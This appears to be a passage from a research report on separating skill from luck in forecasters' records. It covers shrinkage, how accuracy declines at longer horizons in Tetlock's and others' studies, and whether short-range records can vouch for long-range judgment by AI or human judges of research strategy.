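Lasting skill has been much harder to find in mutual funds, despite their long records and strong incentives. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross‐Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, compared the returns of American share funds with what luck alone would produce. They subtracted each fund's average advantage over a benchmark, drew months at random from the adjusted returns, and measured how widely results varied among these simulated funds with no skill. Few real funds did well enough to suggest that skill covered their costs. When Fama and French added the costs back, they found signs of both good and bad judgment, but only at the extremes of performance.

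In an earlier version of the paper, Fama and French also checked whether past winners kept winning. Any persistence was temporary, and it largely disappeared after 1992.

Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010) estimated how many apparently skilled funds were merely lucky. After correcting for luck, they found a significant share of skilled funds before 1996 but almost none by 2006. A similar correction applies to judges. If 100 guessers take a test that each has a 5% chance of passing, about five will pass. So if 12 out of 100 mostly unskilled judges pass, luck probably accounts for about five of them.

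The results depend on whether the test accounts for correlation between funds. Fama and French drew the same months for all funds, which preserved the funds' tendency to do well or badly together. Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017) tested British funds with this method and with a simpler one that ignores the tendency. Before fees, 95% of managers failed to beat luck by the simpler method, and all of them failed by Fama and French's. However, Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, argue that Fama and French's method can miss funds with real skill, so its negative results don't prove that no fund has skill.

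Competition probably explains much of the contrast with superforecasters. A fund manager who buys an underpriced share pushes up its price, and rivals look for the same bargains. A forecaster's insight into a North Korean nuclear test doesn't make the test harder to predict. Choosing research directions seems closer to forecasting in this respect, although an advantage over rival laboratories could vanish if they all used the same AI judge. It is closer to investing in that payoffs are noisy and independent results are scarce.

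### Shrinking a record towards the average

The standard remedy for picking a lucky winner is to assume that part of any unusual record is luck. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The estimate of a judge's skill is

group average + B × (judge's record − group average)

where B is the share of the variation between records that comes from real differences in skill:

B = variance of skill/(variance of skill + variance of luck)

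B is 0 if everyone has the same skill, in which case the best estimate for each judge is the group average, and 1 if luck plays no part, in which case the record needs no correction. The year-to-year correlation of 0.65 in the Good Judgment Project can serve as a rough value of B. With that value, we would expect a forecaster who was two standard deviations better than average one year to be about 1.3 standard deviations better the next.

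With ten decisions, the correction is much larger. Suppose a group of judges is right 55% of the time on average, and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of five percentage points. Luck adds a standard deviation of about 16 points to a record of ten decisions, so B is only 0.09, and a judge who got nine of the ten right has an estimated accuracy of 58%. With 100 decisions, B rises to about 0.5, so a judge who got 70 right has an estimated accuracy of 63% and is a better choice than the judge who got nine out of ten.

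To use the formula, the laboratory has to know how much skill varies. In teaching notes on Fama and French's work, the economist Cochrane explains that one can infer this from how much more widely records spread than they would from luck alone. In the example, the spread would be 15.7 points from luck alone and 16.4 from luck and skill together. But with only 100 judges, the measured spread is uncertain by more than one point, so the laboratory couldn't tell whether its judges differed in skill at all. It would have to base B partly on evidence from elsewhere.

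It also has to decide which group a judge belongs to. For a new AI model, the group might be earlier models from the same developer, all current models, or the laboratory's own researchers. With a B of 0.09, moving the group average from 50% to 60% raises the estimate for a judge with nine out of ten right from about 54% to 63%. After ten decisions, the choice of group therefore affects the estimate more than almost anything the judge has done.

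## Does forecast accuracy fall to chance over long horizons?

The sample sizes so far assume that a judge's edge over chance is the same at every time horizon, which may be wrong. If a judge is right 60% of the time about next year but can only guess about the next decade, no number of resolved ten-year decisions will reveal any skill. People who think accuracy falls this way sometimes cite Philip Tetlock, whose Good Judgment Project also supplied the best evidence that forecasting skill lasts.

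### The five-year claim

In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that in Tetlock's earlier research "the accuracy of expert predictions declined toward chance five years out". They also wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict political or economic events ten years ahead, apart from the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. They attributed this to the large, unpredictable consequences that small events can have.

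The earlier research is the study in Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Muehlhauser's report for Open Philanthropy, Tetlock asked specialists about the future of roughly 60 countries. Each specialist made forecasts about four countries, two inside their field and two outside it. Most questions offered three possible futures, and the specialist gave a probability for each. For example, a country's economic growth could speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next two or five years, and the largest party in parliament could lose, keep or strengthen its position after the next one or two elections.

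Some forecasts were for as far as 25 years ahead, but when the book came out, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. Tetlock therefore compared "short-term" forecasts of one or two years with "long-term" forecasts, mostly of three to five years. The non-experts in the table are specialists making forecasts outside their own fields.

| | Discrimination, short-term | Discrimination, long-term | Calibration error, short-term | Calibration error, long-term |
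|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Experts | 0.027 | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| Non-experts | 0.023 | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.020 |

Someone who could not tell likely events from unlikely ones would have a discrimination of zero. At the longer horizon, the experts' discrimination was about a fifth lower and the non-experts' was less than a tenth lower, so both were still far from zero. By Tetlock's conversion, a discrimination of 0.01 means the forecasts predicted about 6% of the variation in outcomes. The share predicted by the experts' forecasts therefore fell from about 16% to about 13%.

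Calibration hardly changed. The typical gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies grew from about 15 percentage points to 16 for experts and shrank from about 15 to 14 for non-experts. A calibration error of 0.01 corresponds to a gap of 10 points, and an error of 0.04 to a gap of 20.

The phrase "toward chance" is therefore literally true, but it suggests a much steeper fall than the figures show. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) likewise notes that the experts remained significantly above chance and that Tetlock may have been too pessimistic about his own data.

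The forecasts look worse when compared with those of someone who always states the base rate. By the earlier formula for the Brier score, a forecaster beats that person only if discrimination exceeds calibration error. The experts beat the base rate by 0.004 in their short-term forecasts and fell short of it by 0.005 in their long-term ones. The non-experts were within 0.001 of it at both horizons. (Someone who states the base rate has the advantage of knowing in advance how often each kind of event will happen.) By this standard the experts lost their lead within five years, but the lead was very small to begin with. Discrimination matters more to a laboratory that only needs to know which of two directions is more promising, and most of it remained at the long horizon.

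Results at two horizons also provide little evidence about accuracy at longer ones. If short-term means about a year and a half and long-term about four years, a straight line through the experts' two discrimination figures reaches zero after about 13 years. If discrimination instead shrinks by the same proportion each year, about a third of the short-term figure remains at 13 years. Both curves fit the data equally well. The short-term and long-term questions also differed in more than their dates, since predicting the result of one election is a different problem from predicting the results of two.

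As Tarsney notes, Fye and colleagues concluded that long-term technology forecasts succeeded less often than random guesses. But it is hard to define a random guess about the date of an invention, and Muehlhauser did not find their version convincing.

### A test over 25 years

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (*Futures & Foresight Science*, 2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues correct the popular reading of the 2005 study. They write that the study did not show that forecasting beyond three or five years is futile, because it had "no data bearing directly on that controversy". They also reject the claim that the experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, although they confirm that experts had trouble beating simple base rates.

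By 2022 the 25-year forecasts had come due, and Tetlock and colleagues could score two small sets of them. In 1988, 13 people had estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates (20 countries, and terrorist groups as a single entry) would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. To count, a candidate had to declare that it had nuclear weapons and carry out at least one verifiable test. In 1997, 34 people answered the same question about a slightly different list of 21. They also estimated the chance of 40 possible secessions and border changes. (A further question, about nuclear war over as long as a century, cannot be fully scored until 2097.)

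Tetlock and colleagues chose borders and nuclear status to give forecasters a reasonable chance. Both change slowly, and someone who follows the subject can see some of the causes coming, whereas nobody could be expected to name the American president 25 years ahead. They picked countries where a change was at least conceivable, because a question such as whether Iceland will build a bomb would be too easy.

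Four of the 13 in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as experts on nuclear proliferation because they had made a career of the subject or written about it. Nine of the 34 counted as experts on borders. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Topic and horizon | Share that changed | Always stating the base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
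| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Even after 25 years, neither group was close to chance. A forecaster who could not tell the cases apart would give the same average probability to changes that happened and changes that did not. On proliferation, experts gave an average of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that did not, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. On borders, experts gave 37% and 14%, and non-experts gave 41% and 14%.

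Expertise helped only on proliferation. Tetlock and colleagues measured its effect with Cohen's d, here the average difference between the two groups' scores divided by the standard deviation of that difference across questions. The experts' advantage on proliferation was d = 0.40 (p < 0.001). On borders there was a tiny difference in favour of the non-experts (d = 0.08, p = 0.41).

Error also grew about 2.5 times as fast on borders as on proliferation, by 0.005 a year compared with 0.002. Part of any such growth comes from the questions themselves. More countries change over 25 years than over five, so a forecaster who states the base rate also scores worse at the longer horizon. Between 5 and 25 years, the error of that baseline rose by 0.08 on both topics. The forecasters' error rose by about as much on borders (0.09), but the proliferation experts' error rose by only 0.03. Their lead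 over the base rate shrank only from 0.06 at ten years to 0.05 at 25.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the physics and engineering of building a bomb are much better understood than the politics of redrawing a border. Some research questions may be predictable for similar reasons. Researchers can probably predict whether an experiment will be affordable in ten years better than they can predict which of two theories other researchers will find more useful by then.

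Averaging many people's forecasts also helped, most of all at 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues think that forecasters looking that far ahead disagree largely because of random errors, which averaging cancels out. A laboratory with several judges might therefore gain most by averaging their judgments on the decisions whose outcomes are furthest off.

They also extended the trend in each topic beyond 25 years. On this projection, border forecasts become no better than always saying 50% soon after year 50, while proliferation forecasts are still better after a century. But always saying 50% scores 0.25, which is very poor for events that seldom happen. On borders at 25 years, the forecasters scored 0.15 and always predicting the base rate scored 0.17, so their lead over the base rate could disappear long before year 50.

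### How much three countries can show

The nuclear result rests on 126 scores for each group: 21 candidates at three horizons in each of two years. If these were independent, they would be more than enough. By the standard used for the earlier sample sizes, detecting an effect of d = 0.40 takes

(2.487/0.40)² ≈ 39

independent questions. But there were only 23 different candidates, because 19 of them appeared in both years, and each horizon includes the shorter ones. A country that tests a bomb within five years has also tested one within ten and within 25.

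Only three countries changed status. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. The answer was yes in ten of the 126 cases, and all ten came from these three events, five of them from Pakistan's. Even the three events were not independent, since Pakistan's tests followed India's.

If all the scores for one candidate carry the same information, which is an extreme assumption, the 126 scores count as only 23 independent scores. The experts' lead then shrinks from 4.5 standard errors to 1.9, and the p-value rises to about 7%. The correct figure is somewhere between 1.9 and 4.5 standard errors. A new study with 23 independent questions would have about a 61% chance of detecting an effect this large with a one-sided test.

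Nearly three-fifths of the experts' lead comes from the ten cases involving India, Pakistan and North Korea, as calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. One expert wrote in 1997, "I worry about South Asia and North Korea", and Tetlock and colleagues think this reasoning was common among proliferation specialists but not outsiders. That is a point in favour of expertise, but it also means that the 15 experts were partly repeating one shared view, which turned out to be right about three countries.

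The rest of the experts' lead is harder to attribute to a few lucky guesses, because it comes from giving lower probabilities to countries that did not build a bomb. When experts gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. So the experts didn't identify the real cases simply by predicting a bomb more often.

Tetlock and colleagues also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. If Iran had acquired nuclear weapons after 2008, the experts' lead would have grown slightly, to d = 0.43. If Iraq, Libya and Saudi Arabia had acquired them as well, the lead would have shrunk to d = 0.36. The result therefore doesn't depend on Iran having remained without nuclear weapons. These checks use the same forecasters and mostly the same countries, so they can't replace a second study.

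The border result is also weaker than it looks. Of the nine changes, three involved Ethiopia, two involved Russia and two involved Serbia. Even if the 40 questions were independent, a test that counted each question once would have only a 35% chance of detecting a fairly small advantage (d = 0.2). The lack of a difference makes a large advantage for border experts unlikely, but they could still have a small one.

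Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the study. They attribute whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". The long-range questions were an afterthought in the larger project, and participants answered them at about one country a minute. Participants could choose only multiples of 10%, and 65% of all their answers were zero. The researchers judged expertise mostly by participants' own descriptions of their work. They see the study as a way to start a conversation about better ones.

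Even so, the study refutes the strongest version of the claim, that nobody can predict anything in world politics 25 years ahead. It does not show how common such predictable questions are. A laboratory has no reason to expect its most important decisions to be among them.

### Harder questions or longer horizons?

Much larger datasets exist for shorter horizons, but their results seem to conflict until one separates how hard a question is from how far ahead it resolves.

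In the Good Judgment Project, ordinary forecasters' accuracy fell steeply as the horizon lengthened. Muehlhauser obtained a chart from the project's unpublished fourth annual report, covering its last three years. The chart shows AUC, the probability that a forecaster rated a randomly chosen event that happened as more likely than a randomly chosen event that did not. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were roughly at chance. Superforecasters were well above it, and they were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Both groups were almost always right just before the close.

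It would be odd if volunteers forecast no better than chance a year ahead when Tetlock's earlier specialists beat chance four years ahead. The most likely explanation is that the two projects asked different kinds of questions. Most of the Good Judgment Project's forecasts also looked only one to six months ahead, so the figures for 375 days probably come from a small and unusual group of questions. Muehlhauser concludes that the chart is at least compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer periods.

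Data from two public forecasting sites show how much the mix of questions affects measured accuracy. Dillon (2021), in *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, analysed 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, where anyone can post a question. The average Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.162 for predictions less than a year ahead and 0.140 for those more than five years ahead. Taken at face value, these scores mean that people predicted the distant future better than the near future.

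Dillon also calculated the score that perfectly calibrated forecasters would expect from the same probabilities. That expected score fell from 0.138 to 0.118, which accounts for nearly all of the improvement. People gave more extreme probabilities on the long-range questions, probably because many of those questions had fairly obvious answers. The gap between the actual and expected scores stayed between 0.022 and 0.024 at every horizon.

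Suppose, for example, that a site collects forecasts about football matches and about whether certain countries will still exist in ten years. The match forecasts score 0.22 a month ahead and 0.20 a day ahead, where lower is better. The country forecasts score 0.04 ten years ahead and 0.01 one year ahead. Accuracy gets worse with distance on both kinds of question. But if all the forecasts are averaged by horizon, those made ten years ahead score far better than those made a day or a month ahead, because nobody makes ten-year forecasts about football matches. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and Dillon points to evidence that it occurs on PredictionBook.

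On Metaculus, where moderators check the wording of questions, accuracy fell at longer horizons, as expected. Across 798 questions, the Brier score of the community's combined forecast rose from 0.151 at horizons of less than a year to 0.169 at the longest ones. The change is small, and the mix of questions may also have affected it. On both sites, events at longer horizons happened less often than people predicted. Dillon suggests that forecasters are reluctant to give a plausible event a very low probability when there is still a lot of time for it to happen.

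Dillon also warns that long-range forecasts tend to share sources of error. The pandemic, for instance, probably affected many forecasts made in 2015 on apparently unrelated topics. A long-range record therefore provides less evidence than the number of forecasts in it suggests. A ten-year forecast has ten times as long as a one-year forecast to be affected by shocks that disrupt many forecasts at once.

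A laboratory that wants to measure how the forecast horizon affects its own judges' accuracy should therefore ask them the same question repeatedly. It can ask each year for the probability that direction A will reach a certain milestone by 2035, then compare the accuracy of the forecasts after 2035. This keeps the difficulty of the question the same for every forecast, so only the horizon changes.

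### When distance distorts the forecast itself

Long-range forecasts can also look bad for reasons unrelated to how predictable events are. In prediction markets, traders buy contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens. A trader who buys a contract on an event five years away can't use that money until then. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) argues that traders with better uses for their money therefore stay away, which makes prices for distant events less accurate. It cites Page and Clemen's 2013 study of 1,787 markets, in which prices were fairly well calibrated shortly before the end but significantly biased for events further off. The two largest markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, now pay interest on some positions, partly to address this.

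Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured the bias using 353 million trades on those two markets. Le fitted the equation

log odds of the event = a + b × log odds implied by the price

to trades at different distances from the end. If a is close to zero, a slope b of 1 means that the prices are well calibrated. A slope above 1 means that they are too close to 50%, and a slope of 0 would mean that they carry no information. On Kalshi, the average slope rose from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 for trades more than a month ahead.

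These prices were therefore too close to 50 cents, and the events were more predictable than the prices implied. The effect was largest in politics, where a price of 70 cents a week before the end corresponded to a probability of about 83%. Le's slope measures calibration, not how much discrimination fell at longer horizons. But a laboratory whose judges' probabilities drift towards 50% on distant questions should check whether the judges lack information or are just being too cautious.

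The timing of rewards can distort forecasts as well. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, consider forecasters who care more about a reward now than the same reward later. Suppose Alice has won the first game of a best-of-three match, and a forecaster will be scored as soon as the match ends. Alice can win early, in the second game, but Bob can only win in the third. An impatient forecaster gives extra weight to the early score, and so gets the best expected result by overstating Alice's chances. With the Brier score, the best forecast is

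(p + er)/(1 + er)

where p is the true probability that Alice wins the match, e is the probability that she wins early, and r is the extra value of the earlier reward. If each game is a coin flip, p is 0.75 and e is 0.5. A forecaster who values the early reward 20% more should say 77% instead of 75%.

Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence of such behaviour in data from a Metaculus tournament, and conclude that existing forecasts of this kind probably overstate the chance that events will happen early. The same thing could happen in a laboratory that rewarded staff who predicted a breakthrough as soon as it happened, but made everyone else wait until the deadline. Scoring all forecasts on the same fixed date would remove the incentive, but forecasters who were right early would also have to wait.

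There is little evidence about AI forecasters beyond short horizons. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that AI models and a prediction market became more accurate as events approached. Some models beat the market when events were further away, but the market did better near the end because it incorporated news faster. The ranking of models can also depend on the horizon. In a simulation in *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), more capable models forecast better than less capable ones at the shortest horizon but worse at the longest.

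### What decay does to the sample size

Even a gradual decline in accuracy makes skill much harder to detect. If a judge's edge falls from ten percentage points to five, the number of decisions needed to detect it rises from 153 to 617, and each decision takes longer to resolve.

Suppose a judge is right 60% of the time at a one-year horizon, and that this edge over chance halves with every five years added to the horizon. The halving rate is invented. The table uses the earlier laboratory's 4.8 usable decisions a year.

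| Horizon | Judge's accuracy | Decisions needed | Years of decisions | Years including the wait for the last result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 year | 60% | 153 | 32 | 33 |
| 6 years | 55% | 617 | 129 | 135 |
| 11 years | 52.5% | 2,472 | 515 | 526 |

If a single laboratory goes from a one-year to a six-year horizon, the weaker edge adds 97 years of decisions, while the longer wait for outcomes adds only five years. Real laboratories would probably need even more time, since they would abandon more of the distant decisions or become unable to score them.

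If about 129 laboratories pooled their results, they could together make 617 decisions in one year, provided the decisions were independent. However many laboratories took part, they would still have to wait six years for the outcomes, and by then developers would have replaced the AI judge several times.

How quickly an edge declines is uncertain, but *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) offers a rough guide. Experts' discrimination fell from 0.027 on short-term forecasts to 0.021 on long-term ones. Discrimination is an average squared difference, so a judge who is right 60% of the time on even choices has a discrimination of 0.01, and one who is right 55% of the time has 0.0025. Because the sample size also depends on the squared edge, the number of decisions needed is roughly inversely proportional to discrimination. A similar fall would therefore raise the number needed from 153 to about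 197.

At that pace, and if discrimination shrank by the same proportion each year, the edge over chance would take about 14 years to halve. For the Good Judgment Project's ordinary volunteers, it seems to have disappeared within about a year. A laboratory can't tell in advance which rate of decline its own decisions will resemble, and the difference affects the sample size it needs more than almost any choice about the test.

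A judge's measured accuracy can also decline without any loss of skill. In the earlier example, where A had a 70% chance of success and B had 40%, a judge who always recognised the better option looked 78% accurate in the cases where exactly one succeeded. Over a longer period, reorganisations, rivals and accidents might affect both projects, leaving A with a 60% chance and B with 50%. The same judge would still pick the better option every time but would look only 60% accurate, and the test would need 153 such cases instead of 18. The choice would also matter less, because picking A would add 10 percentage points to the chance of success instead of 30.

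This is why a judge's record on distant questions needs to be compared with the records of others who answered the same questions at the same time. If everyone's accuracy falls, the world has probably become harder to predict, but if only one judge's falls, that judge's methods probably don't suit distant questions.

A decline in accuracy between two horizons is harder to detect than better-than-chance accuracy at either one. To show that a judge's accuracy has fallen from 60% at one horizon to 55% at another, a laboratory would need about 1,200 resolved decisions at each horizon, twice as many as it takes to show that the 55% judge is better than a coin flip. At 4.8 decisions a year, collecting the 1,200 decisions for one horizon would take about 250 years.

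## Can short-range records or other indirect measures vouch for long-range judgment?

A laboratory can find out fairly soon whether a judge is good at predicting small experiments. It can use that record to decide whether to trust the judge about ten-year programmes only to the extent that short-range and long-range skill are correlated, and there is little direct evidence about that correlation beyond five years.

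### How much trust carries over

Suppose the correlation between skill on short-range questions and skill on long-range ones is r. If a judge is z standard deviations better than average on short-range questions, we expect the judge to be r × z standard deviations better than average on long-range ones. This is the shrinkage formula again, with r in place of B.

With a correlation of 0.3, we would expect a judge in about the top 2% on short questions (two standard deviations above average) to be only 0.6 standard deviations above average on long ones. The judge would still have about a 26% chance of being worse than average at long range. If even good judges barely beat a coin flip at ten years, an advantage of 0.6 standard deviations could also be too small to matter.

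To measure the correlation, the laboratory needs many judges who have records at both horizons. The usual formula for the number of judges is

n = 3 + (2.80/w)², where w = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

The 2.80 is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% test plus 0.84 for 80% power. A two-sided test makes sense because the correlation could be negative. Tetlock and colleagues raise the possibility that the best short-range forecasters are adapted to ordinary times and more likely to be blindsided by extreme events.

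| True correlation | Judges needed |
|---|---:|
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.2 | 194 |
| 0.1 | 783 |

The table assumes that each judge's record measures skill perfectly, but luck also affects real records, which makes the correlation look weaker than it is. The Good Judgment Project's data implied a consistency of about 0.75 for a record of 50 questions and 0.38 for a record of ten. If every judge answers 50 short-range questions and ten long-range ones, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.3 × √(0.75 × 0.38), or about 0.16. The laboratory would then need about 300 judges to detect it.

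It would also have to wait for the long-range questions to resolve, and 300 AI judges built from a handful of models would count as far fewer than 300 independent judges.

### Evidence up to about five years

The most direct evidence comes from Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein, specialists' short-term and long-term forecasts in that study had correlations of 0.53 for calibration and 0.44 for discrimination. With a correlation of 0.44, a judge two standard deviations above average on short-term questions would have about a 16% chance of being below average on long-term ones.

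The correlations between forecasts inside and outside a specialist's own field were lower, at 0.39 for calibration and 0.31 for discrimination. So a track record may become a less reliable guide when the subject changes than when the forecast horizon lengthens from one or two years to three to five. A laboratory that tests a judge on small experiments and then asks them about a major programme changes both the subject and the horizon.

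Even when the horizon stays the same, skill carries over imperfectly. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that the correlation between forecasters' rankings in successive seasons of the Good Judgment Project was 0.37 in one comparison and 0.44 in another. The 0.65 mentioned earlier comes from a different analysis. When researchers randomly split 515 forecasters' questions into two halves, the forecasters' scores on the halves had a correlation of 0.75. Random halves come from the same period and the same mix of subjects, which probably explains much of the difference.

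The 0.53 and 0.44 may somewhat overstate transfer, since two-year and five-year forecasts about the same country cover some of the same events. Tetlock's slides *How much better can we get* report that teams of superforecasters predicted events 400 days ahead as well as regular forecasters predicted them 150 days ahead, which is also encouraging, but 400 days is still a short horizon for a research programme.

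### A tournament about existential risk

A record on short questions would be especially useful where experts disagree about the distant future and cannot persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute deliberately set up such a disagreement in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. They forecast both near-term events and the risk of human extinction by 2100. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they went through four stages of deliberation, with incentives for accuracy and for explanations that improved others' forecasts.

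*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist predicted a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster predicted 9% and 1%. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that neither group persuaded the other much in four months of discussion, and that the two groups differed most about long-run threats from AI.

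By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and that the differences were not statistically significant. If one side had been much more accurate, an outsider would have had a reason to prefer its view of the long run.

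The two groups nearly tied overall, but the results differed somewhat by subject. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result that occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---:|---:|
| MATH benchmark (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU benchmark (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
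| QuALITY benchmark (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the specialists more so. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The four AI results do not establish that the specialists are also right about AI risk. All four reflect fast progress in AI, so they are closer to one successful prediction than to four, and someone can be right about the speed of progress but wrong about whether it leads to extinction.

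The Institute also checked whether individuals' short-run accuracy correlated with their beliefs about various long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was significant.

This result is not evidence that short-range skill fails to carry over to long-range questions. The study compared short-run accuracy with long-run beliefs, not long-run accuracy, because nobody yet knows who is right about 2100. If the best and worst short-range forecasters hold the same range of views about 2100, giving more weight to the best will barely change the overall estimate, even if their skill carries over perfectly.

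The test could also have missed a modest relationship. With 169 people, it had at most an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.21, and luck in the accuracy scores would have lowered that chance. The questions may also have measured the relevant skill poorly. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events and slow-moving trends. People who always expect little to change will do well on such questions, but their success is weak evidence of whether they would recognise a coming catastrophe.

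The next questions resolve in 2030. The Institute plans to compare accuracy on the early questions with accuracy at five to eight years, which would directly test whether short-range accuracy predicts long-range accuracy. It has about twice the 85 participants needed to detect a correlation of 0.3, but luck in both sets of scores could easily double the number needed.

### Nuclear war over a century

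Tetlock and colleagues faced a similar problem with the nuclear war forecasts they collected in 1997. They asked the proliferation experts and the non-experts for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon against a military or civilian target within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The last two columns of the table, which are not from the study, show what each group's ten-year forecast would imply if the risk stayed constant.

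| Horizon | Experts | Non-experts | Implied by experts' 10-year forecast | Implied by non-experts' 10-year forecast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% | 12% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% | 23% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% | 40% | 75% |

No such attack happened in the first 25 years, so the experts' lower forecasts scored better. Their average Brier score over the two shorter horizons was 0.01, compared with 0.06 for non-experts. The experts had also predicted more accurately which countries would build nuclear weapons. But the two groups gave almost the same forecasts for 50 and 100 years. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that knowing who was more skilled could not reduce the uncertainty about nuclear war by 2047 or 2097.

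The last two columns suggest one reason why the forecasts converged. The experts' 100-year forecast is what their ten-year forecast implies if the annual risk stays constant, whereas the non-experts' is far below it. This comparison is rough, because compounding a group's average forecast exaggerates the long-run risk if its members disagree. Perhaps the non-experts thought the first decade was unusually dangerous, but people also often underestimate how quickly small risks add up. A 1% annual risk becomes a 63% risk over a century. So the agreement at 100 years may partly be an accident of how people answer questionnaires.

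The experts' lead on nuclear war also depends on the single fact that no war occurred. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the experts would have scored 0.85, worse than the non-experts' 0.73. Any judge who rightly considered a disaster unlikely would likewise score poorly if it happened. One result on such a question is very weak evidence of skill, however many people answered it.

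### Finding skilled forecasters sooner

A more modest goal is to identify good short-range judges before many outcomes are known. Himmelstein (2021) describes a "cold start problem" in which past accuracy is the best predictor of future accuracy, but nobody can measure it until some events have resolved. The usual advice is to collect at least 100 resolved questions.

*Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters* (Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock, 2025) addresses how quickly skilled forecasters can be identified. If a laboratory could identify them sooner, it would need fewer outcomes at the horizon it tests. To trust them at a longer horizon, it would still have to assume that their skill carries over.

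Another approach uses a crowd's forecast in place of the outcome. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, developed a method that can score a forecast immediately, by its squared distance from the crowd's average or a similar consensus. If the true chance is p, a forecaster says q, and the crowd's forecast is right on average but typically misses by s, the expected score is

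(q − p)² + s²

This is the expected Brier score with s² in place of p(1 − p). If an event has an even chance and the crowd is typically off by ten percentage points, that term falls from 0.25 to 0.01. By the same calculation as before, it would take about 25 questions instead of 618 to distinguish a perfect forecaster from one who is off by ten points, and none of the questions would have to resolve.

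This saving depends on the crowd's errors cancelling out over many questions. If the crowd is always ten percentage points too high, a forecaster who makes the same mistake will get a perfect score of zero, while one who knows the true chances will get 0.01. More questions would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. The proxy also ranks forecasters wrongly on the Olympiad question. Someone who gave AI a 60% chance of gold would have had a proxy score of 0.33 against the superforecasters' 2.3%, and someone who copied the 2.3% would have scored zero. Once AI had won gold, the first forecaster's Brier score would have been 0.16 and the second's 0.95.

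The method works fairly well on ordinary short-range questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a test that compared pairs of forecasters by their proxy scores on 30 questions. The forecaster with the better proxy score was more accurate on other questions about 65% of the time. In a later study, 175 people forecast 11 events. Their proxy scores on about half of the events correlated at 0.44 with their accuracy on the rest, and the scores identified poor forecasters slightly better than strong ones. A related method, surrogate scoring, is meant to correct for bias in the crowd, but it requires a model of that bias.

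A laboratory could therefore use proxy scores to drop careless judges early. Those scores are much less suitable for choosing a judge of research strategy, because the most valuable judge may be the one who correctly sees promise in a direction that most researchers dismiss.

### A one-hour test

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy, a correlation of about 0.87. The test combines forecasting questions with puzzles about patterns and probability, so scoring it still requires waiting a month or more for the forecasting questions to resolve. An earlier version explained more than 60% of the variation with the forecasting questions and about 40% without them. The test therefore replaces most of a 100-question record with a few quick outcomes, and the puzzles don't require any.

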